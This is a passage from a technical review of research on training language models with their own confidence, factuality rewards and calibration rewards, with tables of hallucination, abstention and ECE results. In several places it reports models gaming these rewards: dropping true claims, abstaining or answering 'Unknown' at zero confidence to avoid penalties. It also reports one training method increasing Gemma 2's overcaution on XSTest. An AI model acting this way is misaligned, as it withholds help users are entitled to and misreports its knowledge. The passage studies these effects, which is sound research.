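Llama-1 first wrote ten biographies of each person. GPT-3.5 split every biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello", and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama-1 then answered each question 20 times, and a program grouped the matching answers. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group, so 15 matching answers out of 20 gave 0.75. A biography's score was the average over its claims. The researchers compared every pair of biographies of the same person, marked the higher-scoring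 one as preferred, and trained Llama-1 on the pairs with DPO. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320 pairs.

This score measures how consistently the model answers the question, but not whether its usual answer agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and 19 of the 20 answers are "cello", the false claim scores 0.95. The method therefore favours subjects the model is sure about more than it favours particular statements about them.

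For comparison, Tian and colleagues also built pairs with FactScore, an automatic checker that counts how many claims Wikipedia supports. The table gives the average numbers of claims per answer for Llama-2. Llama-2-Chat is Meta's own version, which had ordinary preference training on human ratings.

| Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct | False | Share false | Medical: correct | False | Share false |
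|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sample answers | 12.2 | 5.2 | 29.9% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25.2% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 36.4% |
| Pairs scored by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.4% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 29.6% |
| Pairs scored against Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 21.7% |

The paper's headline result, error rates 58% and 40% lower than Llama-2-Chat's, comes from the Wikipedia version. The confidence version's error rates were 39% and 19% lower than Llama-2-Chat's. The Wikipedia version did better on biographies because it made about 50% more correct claims, while both versions made about the same number of false ones.

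With Llama-1, confidence scoring cut false claims per biography from 12.2 to 2.9, but correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6. If the model had shortened its biographies by the same amount but dropped true and false claims in equal proportion, 6.3 false claims would have remained. By this estimate, shorter biographies account for 5.8 of the 9.2 false claims removed, and a better choice of claims accounts for the other 3.4. By the same calculation, length accounts for 1.2 of the 3.1 false claims removed with Llama-2, and better choice for 1.9.

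On medical questions, the confidence-trained Llama-1 made more correct claims but also more false ones, and its error rate fell only slightly, from 37.0% to 35.8%. In Llama-2-Chat's biographies, however, confidence training increased the number of correct claims from 19.0 to 20.9 and reduced the number of false ones from 6.4 to 4.8. This is the paper's clearest case of confidence training making a model more accurate without making it say less.

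Asking the question separately seems to greatly reduce false claims. A variant that takes less compute resampled names at their original place in the biography, and the resulting model made 6.3 false claims per biography, compared with 2.6 with separate questions. The number of correct claims was nearly the same. One plausible reason is that the preceding text makes the model more likely to repeat an error already in it.

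The confidence scores always came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 results do not quite test training a model on its own confidence. FactScore was also the final test, which favours the version trained with it. Human raters confirmed a large improvement for the Wikipedia-trained Llama-1 but did not rate the confidence-trained version.

### A model as judge of its own claims

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) kept most of this procedure but replaced the 20 sampled answers with P(True), the model's own judgement of whether each claim is true.

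The untuned Llama models were overconfident judges, so the researchers trained them to predict which of their answers were correct. The training used the models' answers to about 50,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia and 32,500 from a collection of multiple-choice tasks, which the researchers checked against the known answers. The biographies needed no labels, but this step adds outside information about truth to the score. The full method is therefore not strictly confidence-driven self-training, unlike the version with the untuned judge.

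| Claims per biography | Llama-1: correct | False | Llama-2: correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7 | 16.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 11.0 | 21.3 | 12.6 | 16.2 |
| Untuned judge | 6.2 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Tuned judge | 8.5 | 13.5 | 12.1 | 14.4 |

The second row shows a repeat of Tian and colleagues' method, which gave different results. Both models wrote more correct claims and more incorrect ones, and Llama-1's share of correct claims hardly changed (30.7% to 30.9%). Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that they used too few training prompts in their repeat. Whatever the cause, confidence scoring does not reliably make a model more cautious.

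With the untuned judge, Llama-1's biographies mostly became shorter, losing 19% of their correct claims and 22% of their false ones. With the tuned judge, they contained more correct claims and fewer false ones. Llama-2's share of correct claims rose from 40.5% to 46.5%, which the paper reports as a gain in factuality, but its average biography contained nearly two more false claims than before.

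### Agreement training and non-committal answers

In one variant, the same paper uses something close to a majority-vote reward for factual questions. The researchers grouped a model's answers by meaning, marked the largest group as preferred and the rest as rejected, and trained with DPO. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that grades each answer for truth and informativeness. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

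Subtracting one published score from another separates useful answers from non-committal ones:

| Llama-2-7B on TruthfulQA | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | 11.4% | 49.6% |
| Largest group preferred | 42.3% | 2.1% | 55.6% |
| Untuned judge | 41.1% | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Tuned judge | 53.4% | 1.7% | 44.9% |

Preferring the largest group raised the share of useful answers by 3.3 percentage points and the share of false answers by 6.0 points, while nearly all the non-committal answers disappeared. The paper counts this as an improvement because it ranks methods by the share of answers that are both true and informative. Theory predicts the loss of non-committal answers when they start out in the minority.

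Llama-1 gave few non-committal answers to begin with (3.5%), and the same training lowered its false answers from 69.6% to 66.7%. That comparison is weaker because the starting figures come from other groups' papers. A fine-tuned GPT-3 graded the answers throughout, and an uninformative answer is not always an abstention. Even so, the usual combined score does not show that Llama-2 gave false answers more often after the training.

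### Familiar facts and verified facts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that a model's own view of what is true guided training better than verified facts did. Its experiments fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The training text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself. A filter removed doubtful claims, and another model joined the remaining ones into a new text. If no claims remained, a refusal replaced the text.

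The external filter kept claims that Wikipedia supported. The internal filter was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a claim is true. The researchers trained the probe on labels from the external checker, which covered 250 people for biographies, so this method also needs some external fact-checking. A third filter kept claims at random, and the researchers limited every training text on a given subject to the same number of claims.

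| Training text for Mistral-7B, biographies | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Own text, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

A random filter produced half of the gain without judging truth. It raised the supported share from 29.6% to 53.4% only because the model learned to write much shorter answers and refuse more often. Training also reduced the number of true claims. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 18 true and 44 false claims per request for the untrained model, and 6 true and 2 false for the best trained version.

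The comparison between the two real filters is fairer, because answer lengths and abstention rates are nearly equal. Models trained on internally filtered text made about as many true claims as those trained on externally filtered text, and roughly 30% fewer false ones. Their share of supported claims was higher in all nine combinations of model and subject, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points, even though the externally filtered training text was more accurate.

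The paper attributes the internal filter's advantage to familiarity. Wikipedia contains many facts the model never learned, and training on them may encourage it to make claims about things it doesn't know. The internal filter removes unfamiliar claims even when they are true. Its advantage over the external filter was generally largest for the subjects that appeared least often in an open web corpus, which supports this explanation. The claims that only the internal filter accepted were also shorter and less detailed, so part of the improvement may come from vagueness, since "born in the 1950s" is easier to get right than an exact date.

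In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied more directly how training on unfamiliar facts harms a model's recall of facts it already knew. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

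Their remedy, self-distillation, uses the model's own probabilities differently from a confidence reward. They saved a copy of the model after one round of training on known facts, then added a KL penalty for drifting from that copy. The loss of known facts shrank to about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well. On ordinary instruction data, this loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

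Suppose the copy gives Dar es Salaam a probability of 0.60 and Dodoma 0.25. The penalty is zero when the trained model matches these probabilities, whereas a confidence reward would keep raising the 0.60. Self-distillation therefore preserves correct answers and misconceptions equally well, without increasing the model's confidence in either.

Kaplan and colleagues disagree in part with the familiarity explanation. They found that a model trained on invented facts about name-like entities forgot real facts, but forgot almost nothing when random identifiers replaced the names, even after a million new facts. The form of the names should not matter if new facts do harm by teaching the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They conclude that new facts overwrite old ones with similar internal representations. The two explanations may apply to different errors, since Kaplan and colleagues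 measured lost knowledge, while the errors in the biographies are mostly claims about things the model never knew.

### Why these runs did not collapse

Several differences from the mathematics experiments could explain why the models did not collapse. The researchers fixed their preference pairs or training texts in advance, so a model could not raise its score by drifting towards uniform output. This is the best supported explanation, because Shafayat and colleagues found that using votes stored before training also prevented collapse in mathematics. The factual runs were also short. Most of those in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* lasted 500 steps, and those in *Self-Alignment for Factuality* made five passes through the pairs. But a short run does not prevent collapse on its own, since Intuitor reduced one model to zero accuracy by step 80.

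Scoring by claim also prevents a model from raising its score with repeated or predictable tokens, which raise an average over tokens but add no claims to a biography. The separate questions keep a fluent but false passage from scoring well merely because each word is easy to predict from the words before it.

A long answer also lets the model leave things out. If a biography has ten claims that score 0.9 and two that score 0.3, its average is 0.8, and dropping those two raises it to 0.9. The answer to a short question about Tanzania's capital has no doubtful detail to drop, so a model that doesn't abstain has to name a city. The test results fit this explanation, because the models improved on people whose biographies were absent from training. Little can be inferred about one person from facts about another, so the models must have learned which kinds of claim to avoid.

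But the average stays at 0.9 if the model also drops nine of its ten good claims. The score doesn't reward completeness, so a biography of one safe sentence could score higher than a full and mostly accurate one. Every measure based on the share of claims that are correct has this problem. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* warns that a model might also learn to decline requests about people from groups that its training data covered poorly.

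None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so how much each one matters can only be inferred. The studies also did not rebuild the pairs from the trained model and repeat the process for many rounds, which would more closely resemble the loop that fails in mathematics.

### Self-certainty on knowledge questions

In *Less Data Approximates More*, Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied self-certainty to questions that depend heavily on knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor on 3,000 cybersecurity questions without giving it the answers. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.0% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, and from 26.9% to 47.6% on another cybersecurity benchmark. It barely changed on a third (31.8% to 32.1%) and rose slightly on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge (44.9% to 47.6%).

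Training the same model with a correctness reward on only 100 labelled questions gave almost the same average. A hundred questions can teach very little cybersecurity, so both methods probably helped the model use or present knowledge it already had. The scores do not distinguish a wrong choice from a response with no readable answer, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting, as seen in mathematics.

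Ma and colleagues also studied confident errors by ranking each model's 500 CyberMetric answers with a confidence measure that gives more weight to the tokens most important to the meaning. Of its 25 most confident answers, the untrained model got 16 wrong, while the Intuitor model got 7 wrong. Self-certainty training thus reduced errors among the most confident answers, contrary to the simplest version of the critics' argument. However, the Intuitor model's top 25 answers, 28% of which were wrong, were hardly more reliable than its answers in general. When the researchers ranked by self-certainty, the quantity that training had rewarded, only 3 of the top 25 were wrong.

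A ranking always has a top 25, however confident the model is. These figures therefore cannot show whether training made the model give more wrong answers with near-certainty, as instruction tuning did in Huang and colleagues' tests.

The Intuitor model still made errors. For example, one question asked for the purpose of traceroute, a program that shows the path data packets take through a network. The model described this purpose accurately several times, but it also labelled two options correct, the right one and "to identify the physical location of network routers", and then chose the wrong one.

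HyTuning, the method that the paper proposes, is meant to limit self-certainty training when the reasoning gives the answer little support. It measures how much the final answer gains in probability as the model adds each of its T reasoning steps, and ignores any losses:

gain = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, log p(answer | first t steps) − log p(answer | first t − 1 steps))

The gain sets a weight w = 0.5 · (1 − e^(−0.8 · gain)), which never exceeds 0.5 however well supported the reasoning is. Self-certainty training gets the weight w, and imitation of a verified solution gets 1 − w. A gain of 0.1 gives self-certainty a weight of 0.04, and a gain of 1 gives it 0.28.

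This safeguard covers few questions because it needs a stored solution to fall back on. In the main experiment, only 100 questions had a verified solution. Of the unlabelled questions, 5% got arbitrary stand-in solutions for regularisation, and the rest went through ordinary self-certainty training at full strength.

HyTuning reached 73.2% on CyberMetric and 55.2% on MMLU. It made 4 errors among the 25 most confident answers, compared with 7 for Intuitor, but that difference is too small to settle much. The average accuracy over the four tests is better evidence that the weighting matters: 54.1% for HyTuning, 49.4% for Intuitor alone and 48.9% for an equal mix of the two kinds of training. Four experts also rated 100 of the model's solutions. At least one expert judged the conclusion unsupported in 30% of the fifth of solutions with the lowest gain, compared with about 6% of the rest. Above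 that lowest fifth, gain was a poor indicator of the quality of the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues do not report abstentions. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies considered here trains a model on factual questions using self-certainty, entropy or a majority vote and then reports false answers and abstentions separately. The TruthfulQA figures are the closest evidence, but they are from 2024 and from preference pairs built once. These studies therefore do not test whether the newer rewards make a model guess instead of saying "I don't know". The scoring for such a test would only need to count abstentions separately from correct and false answers.

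### Rewards that consult outside documents

A reward based on retrieved documents can separate confident errors from confident truths, but it requires searching and checking. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO, giving a response a reward of 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between it and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. For the larger model, the hallucination rate in long answers fell by 39.3%. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA's obscure facts and by 21.7% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

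The long answers kept nearly the same number of correct claims and lost mainly false ones. On short questions the models abstained more, but their accuracy largely held up when the researchers told them to make their best guess. A reward that gave partial credit for each supported claim also reduced hallucination, but a general measure of answer quality dropped by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% under the strict rule.

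Checking answers against outside documents does not by itself stop a model from omitting correct information, because "I don't know" contradicts no web page and so always receives full reward. Chen and colleagues relied on a KL penalty to preserve correct answers, and stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, report correct and wrong answers separately, so readers can see the omissions. For short questions, they based the reward on checking answers against known ones and gave a small credit for refusing. The last column of the table covers responses that were neither correct nor wrong, which should be mostly refusals.

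| Qwen3-4B | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, before | 33.7% | 65.9% | 0.4% |
| TriviaQA, after | 45.4% | 28.9% | 25.7% |
| SimpleQA, before | 2.7% | 70.6% | 26.7% |
| SimpleQA, after | 1.8% | 13.0% | 85.2% |

On TriviaQA, the model answered more questions correctly and also declined more often. On SimpleQA, where it could answer almost none of the questions, it learned to decline, and the number of correct answers fell slightly. This is a good outcome for such questions, but it would look like a failure if measured only by accuracy and a large improvement if measured only by errors.

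For biographies, the same researchers used a reward that required every claim to have support. The share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, while the number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 8.0. That works out to about 4.8 correct claims per biography before training and 6.1 after. The share of responses rated fully correct rose from 5% to 44%, but this measure counts refusals as fully correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of requests.

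## What training does to calibration

A reward for high confidence and a reward for accurate confidence sound alike but can push a model in different directions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question and attaches the same confidence c to every answer. A confidence reward grows with c and is highest at 1.0. The Brier score instead charges a penalty of (c − o)², where o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average penalty is

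0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c² = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)²

which is lowest when c is 0.6.

| Confidence | Confidence reward | Correctness reward | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a correctness reward averages 0.60 whatever confidence the model states, so it gives the model no reason to state a lower one. Only the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), favours stating 60%. But computing it requires knowing which answers were right, and confidence-driven self-training lacks that information.

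### Correctness rewards as the baseline

Most reasoning models learn from correctness rewards, so the effect of those rewards on calibration is the natural baseline. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a correctness reward. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on mathematics and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. The table shows both groups' results before and after training with a correctness reward. Confidence is the figure the model states in words, except in the first row.

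| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (token probability) | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA, same task | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| The same model, six other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
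| Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, same subject | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| The same model, five other tests | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |

ECE fell on the kind of task each model had trained on and rose on other tasks. Where ECE fell, accuracy also rose substantially, which can lower ECE even if the stated confidence doesn't improve. For example, a model that states 0.95 confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0.55 when 40% of its answers are right and 0.32 when 63% are. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, so confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

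After training, 37% of the model's answers on HotpotQA were wrong, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same error rate that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

Ma and colleagues' figures for token probability are harder to interpret. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, a mean confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% would put ECE at 0.55 or more, but the paper reports 0.37. The rise in confidence and the ECE values must therefore come from different measures or different questions.

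Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error, which covers only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 while overall ECE fell. This measure cannot exceed ECE under the paper's formula, so the published values are presumably averages over the overconfident groups alone. The increase still suggests that overconfidence worsened where it occurred.

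Correctness rewards allow a model to put all its probability on a single correct response but don't require it, because a model that splits its probability evenly between two correct solutions earns the same full reward. This is a problem for Ma and colleagues' argument that such rewards inevitably cause overconfidence. They assume that a model must put all its probability on one correct response to do best.

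### Pushing entropy up or down

Accuracy can improve without a lasting fall in entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a correctness reward and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy dropped below its starting level. Entropy dipped at first, then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

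They also compared four runs that added α times the model's entropy to the training objective, with α set to 0.002, 0.001, 0 and −0.001. A negative α rewards low entropy, as RENT does. For each run, they plotted the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher values. Training on correctness alone (α = 0) raised the values for both kinds of response and narrowed the gap between them. Both changes were larger with α at −0.001 and smaller with a positive α. The runs that lost more entropy were also more overconfident.

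Because only the entropy term differed, this is good evidence that rewarding low entropy harms calibration even when the model also learns from correct answers. However, the comparison covers only one model, and Jin and colleagues judged calibration from the plotted distributions without computing ECE. A confidence reward used alone could plausibly harm calibration more, since training would include no known answers to maintain accuracy.

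### Fewer abstentions

Training for reasoning can also make models attempt questions they previously left unanswered. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared related models on factual questions. They counted responses with no readable answer as not attempted, and calculated accuracy and ECE only on questions that all the compared models had attempted.

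| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| With reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| After fine-tuning on reasoning examples | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| With reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
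| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both Qwen families, nearly all the drop in abstention had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples. The versions with reinforcement learning attempted about as many questions and had slightly lower ECE. Among the much larger DeepSeek models, R1 attempted more questions than V3 and was better calibrated on the questions both attempted. These results support the claim that reasoning training reduces abstention, but they don't show that the reward was responsible.

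### The contrary result from RLSF

The main evidence that training on confidence can improve calibration comes from RLSF, which ranks ten candidate responses per question by the probability gap in their answers. van Niekerk and colleagues report that it improves calibration on every task they examined without harming accuracy, but the results in their tables are more mixed.

To locate the answer within a response, RLSF appends "So the answer is", lets the model continue, and finds the matching text in the original response. RLSF can train with DPO or PPO. PPO uses a KL penalty and a reward model, which is a copy of the language model trained to predict the ranking. The reward model stays fixed for five epochs.

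The tests used two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and GSM8K, and two multiple-choice sets, CommonsenseQA and ARC Easy. Confidence was the probability of the answer tokens or, in multiple choice, of the token for the chosen option. The table gives values before training, after DPO and after PPO, all with greedy decoding. ECE is in percentage points.

| Model and test | Accuracy: before, DPO, PPO | ECE: before, DPO, PPO |
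|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4%, 71.6%, 78.1% | 20.8, 25.1, 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7%, 50.7%, 58.6% | 42.9, 38.2, 41.9 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98.1%, 96.1%, 98.8% | 7.4, 10.5, 7.8 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6%, 84.7%, 88.1% | 12.2, 17.4, 12.5 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 97.1%, 97.0% | 16.1, 18.8, 5.1 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 59.8%, 61.1% | 25.1, 30.9, 19.6 |

With RLSF, PPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in four of the six cases and raised it slightly in the other two, while DPO raised it in five. PPO with an outside reward model trained on preference data raised ECE in all four arithmetic cases. RLSF with PPO therefore seems to harm calibration less than ordinary preference training does, but it improved calibration by a large amount only on the two multiple-choice tests.

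The starting model explains the result on ARC Easy. Gemma 2 answered 97% of these questions correctly, yet had an ECE of 16.1 points. Overconfidence could account for at most 3 of those points, because confidence cannot exceed 100% and only 3% of the answers were wrong. The other 13 points must be underconfidence, and making such a model surer of its answers improves its calibration. Choosing the most confident of the ten candidates had already lowered ECE to 3.0 without any training. (The paper gives this Gemma model 2 billion parameters in one place and 9 billion in another.)

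By the same calculation, DPO made Gemma 2 more underconfident on ARC Easy. The DPO loss only requires the preferred response to gain probability relative to the rejected one, so both can become less probable. This may be why the two versions of RLSF had such different effects.

Phi-2 was the poorly calibrated model in these tests, and its calibration probably improved more because of higher accuracy than because of a change in confidence. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5. If the model was overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered ECE by 6.7 points, so its mean confidence probably rose slightly.

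One published example shows confidence falling on a false answer. When asked what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject, the model chose "fatigue" over "knowledge" both before and after training, but its probability for the wrong option fell from 0.993 to 0.712. The paper doesn't report how common such cases were.

Differences in how researchers measure confidence seem less likely to explain the disagreement. Damani and colleagues found that answer-token probabilities were inflated because the model usually reaches an answer in its reasoning before writing it out. In their HotpotQA run with a correctness reward, those probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, almost as bad as the 0.37 for stated confidence, although their AUROC was much better (0.72 against 0.50). In Ma and colleagues' tests, ECE was about 0.12 lower with token probabilities than with stated confidence, but it moved in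 the same direction for both measures during training.

Stopping early may also not explain why RLSF avoided collapse. It made five passes through its training data, while the longest-lasting majority-vote run by He and colleagues collapsed after about four, though the datasets differed. RLSF's fixed reward model is a more convincing explanation. A model training under Intuitor or RENT can raise its reward simply by becoming surer of what it writes. Under RLSF, greater certainty doesn't raise the reward unless it changes the text, because the reward model scores only the text. Votes stored before training prevented collapse in mathematics for a similar reason. RLSF with PPO therefore tests whether a model's initial confidence can identify better responses, and provides less evidence about what happens when a model can raise its own reward by becoming more confident.

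Van Niekerk and colleagues report that RLSF also increased Gemma 2's existing tendency to be overcautious when they trained it on XSTest, a collection of prompts for detecting exaggerated safety behaviour. This increase fits the theory of sharpening. A judging model preferred the new responses to the old ones 63% of the time, so the change may have looked like an improvement in safety.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

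Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) as an alternative. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence c. Its reward is

o − (c − o)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

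On HotpotQA, training with RLCR instead of a correctness reward lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy from 63.0% to 62.1%. In mathematics, it lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. The benefit partly carried over to six other tests, where ECE after HotpotQA training was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the correctness reward. An ECE of 0.21 is still large, and outside the training task the RLCR model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%.

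The calibration reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the RLCR model's responses raised its ECE only to 0.09.

A calibration reward can fail badly without a term that rewards correct answers. When a model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct, the Brier penalty averages p(1 − p), so the model can avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier penalty alone, and the model's accuracy fell to practically zero on all four datasets.

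Doubling the Brier penalty creates a subtler version of the problem by making it more rewarding for the model to give up on hard questions. If p is the chance of being right, the best average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. Compared with training on a correctness reward, accuracy on a modified HotpotQA set fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest. On one mathematics dataset it fell to nearly zero. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

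Tan and colleagues prove which combinations of rewards remove this incentive, including the one used in RLCR. But removing it does not guarantee that training will work. RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on that same mathematics dataset, DeepMath, and by about one point at most on the others. Another reward that met their conditions lowered accuracy on the easiest DeepMath questions from 53.1% to 33.1%.

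### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B. The model trained with RLCR scored 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 40.0% for one trained on correctness and also asked to state its confidence. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, and RLCR did better on three of the five mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over all five, it was 0.9 points behind. The loss was clearer in programming, where accuracy on one version of LiveCodeBench fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

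One explanation for the trade-off between accuracy and calibration is that their gradients conflict. If confident responses are more often right, an update that favours right responses also raises average confidence, when an overconfident model's confidence should fall. The derivation holds the accuracy target fixed as the model changes, so it omits that a gain in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Including that effect can remove the conflict, which is consistent with the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) under correctness rewards.

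Their method, DCPO, rewards different parts of a response separately. The tokens of the reasoning and answer receive only the correctness reward. The tokens that state confidence receive a penalty of |c − target|, where

target = λ · (share of the group's rollouts that are right) + (1 − λ) · o

If six of eight rollouts are right and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.875 for each right rollout and 0.375 for each wrong one. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy, about the same as ordinary training on correctness, with an ECE of 0.128. A version without the separation averaged 57.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.258.

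Using the absolute difference instead of its square can encourage overconfidence. If the target were simply 1 or 0, a model with a 60% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 confidence but only 0.40 for stating 1.0, so it would do best by claiming certainty. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this bias but does not always remove it. The low ECE is an experimental result that the reward does not guarantee.

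### Better calibration with no better ranking

In all four baseline comparisons that used the same subject for training and testing, ECE improved but AUROC got worse. Critics have found a related weakness in RLCR itself.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined the confidence that three recent models state before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at a few high values. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model moved probability among a few favoured confidence values and rarely produced others.

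Their explanation is that a model learns little about confidence values it seldom states. Let πᵢ be the probability of stating the value cᵢ, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward over all the values. The gradient for that value is

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.6 in the other 2%. The gradient towards 0.6 is then 0.0024, about one-thirteenth of what it would be if the model stated the two values equally often. A model that is almost always overconfident therefore gets almost no reinforcement towards the better value.

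After RLCR training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. To correct this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model to state a wide range of confidences, based on its success rate over 50 attempts at each question. They report that this step improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

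The weakness does not appear in every study. The AUROC of Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model rose from 0.54 before training to 0.69 after RLCR. In Ma and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.609 to 0.753 after RLCR. The outcome may depend on how varied the model's stated confidence is before training and on the mix of easy and hard questions in the test.

### Rewarding abstention

A model can also learn to withhold doubtful answers without stating a numerical confidence. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a false answer. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence target of 0.5, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

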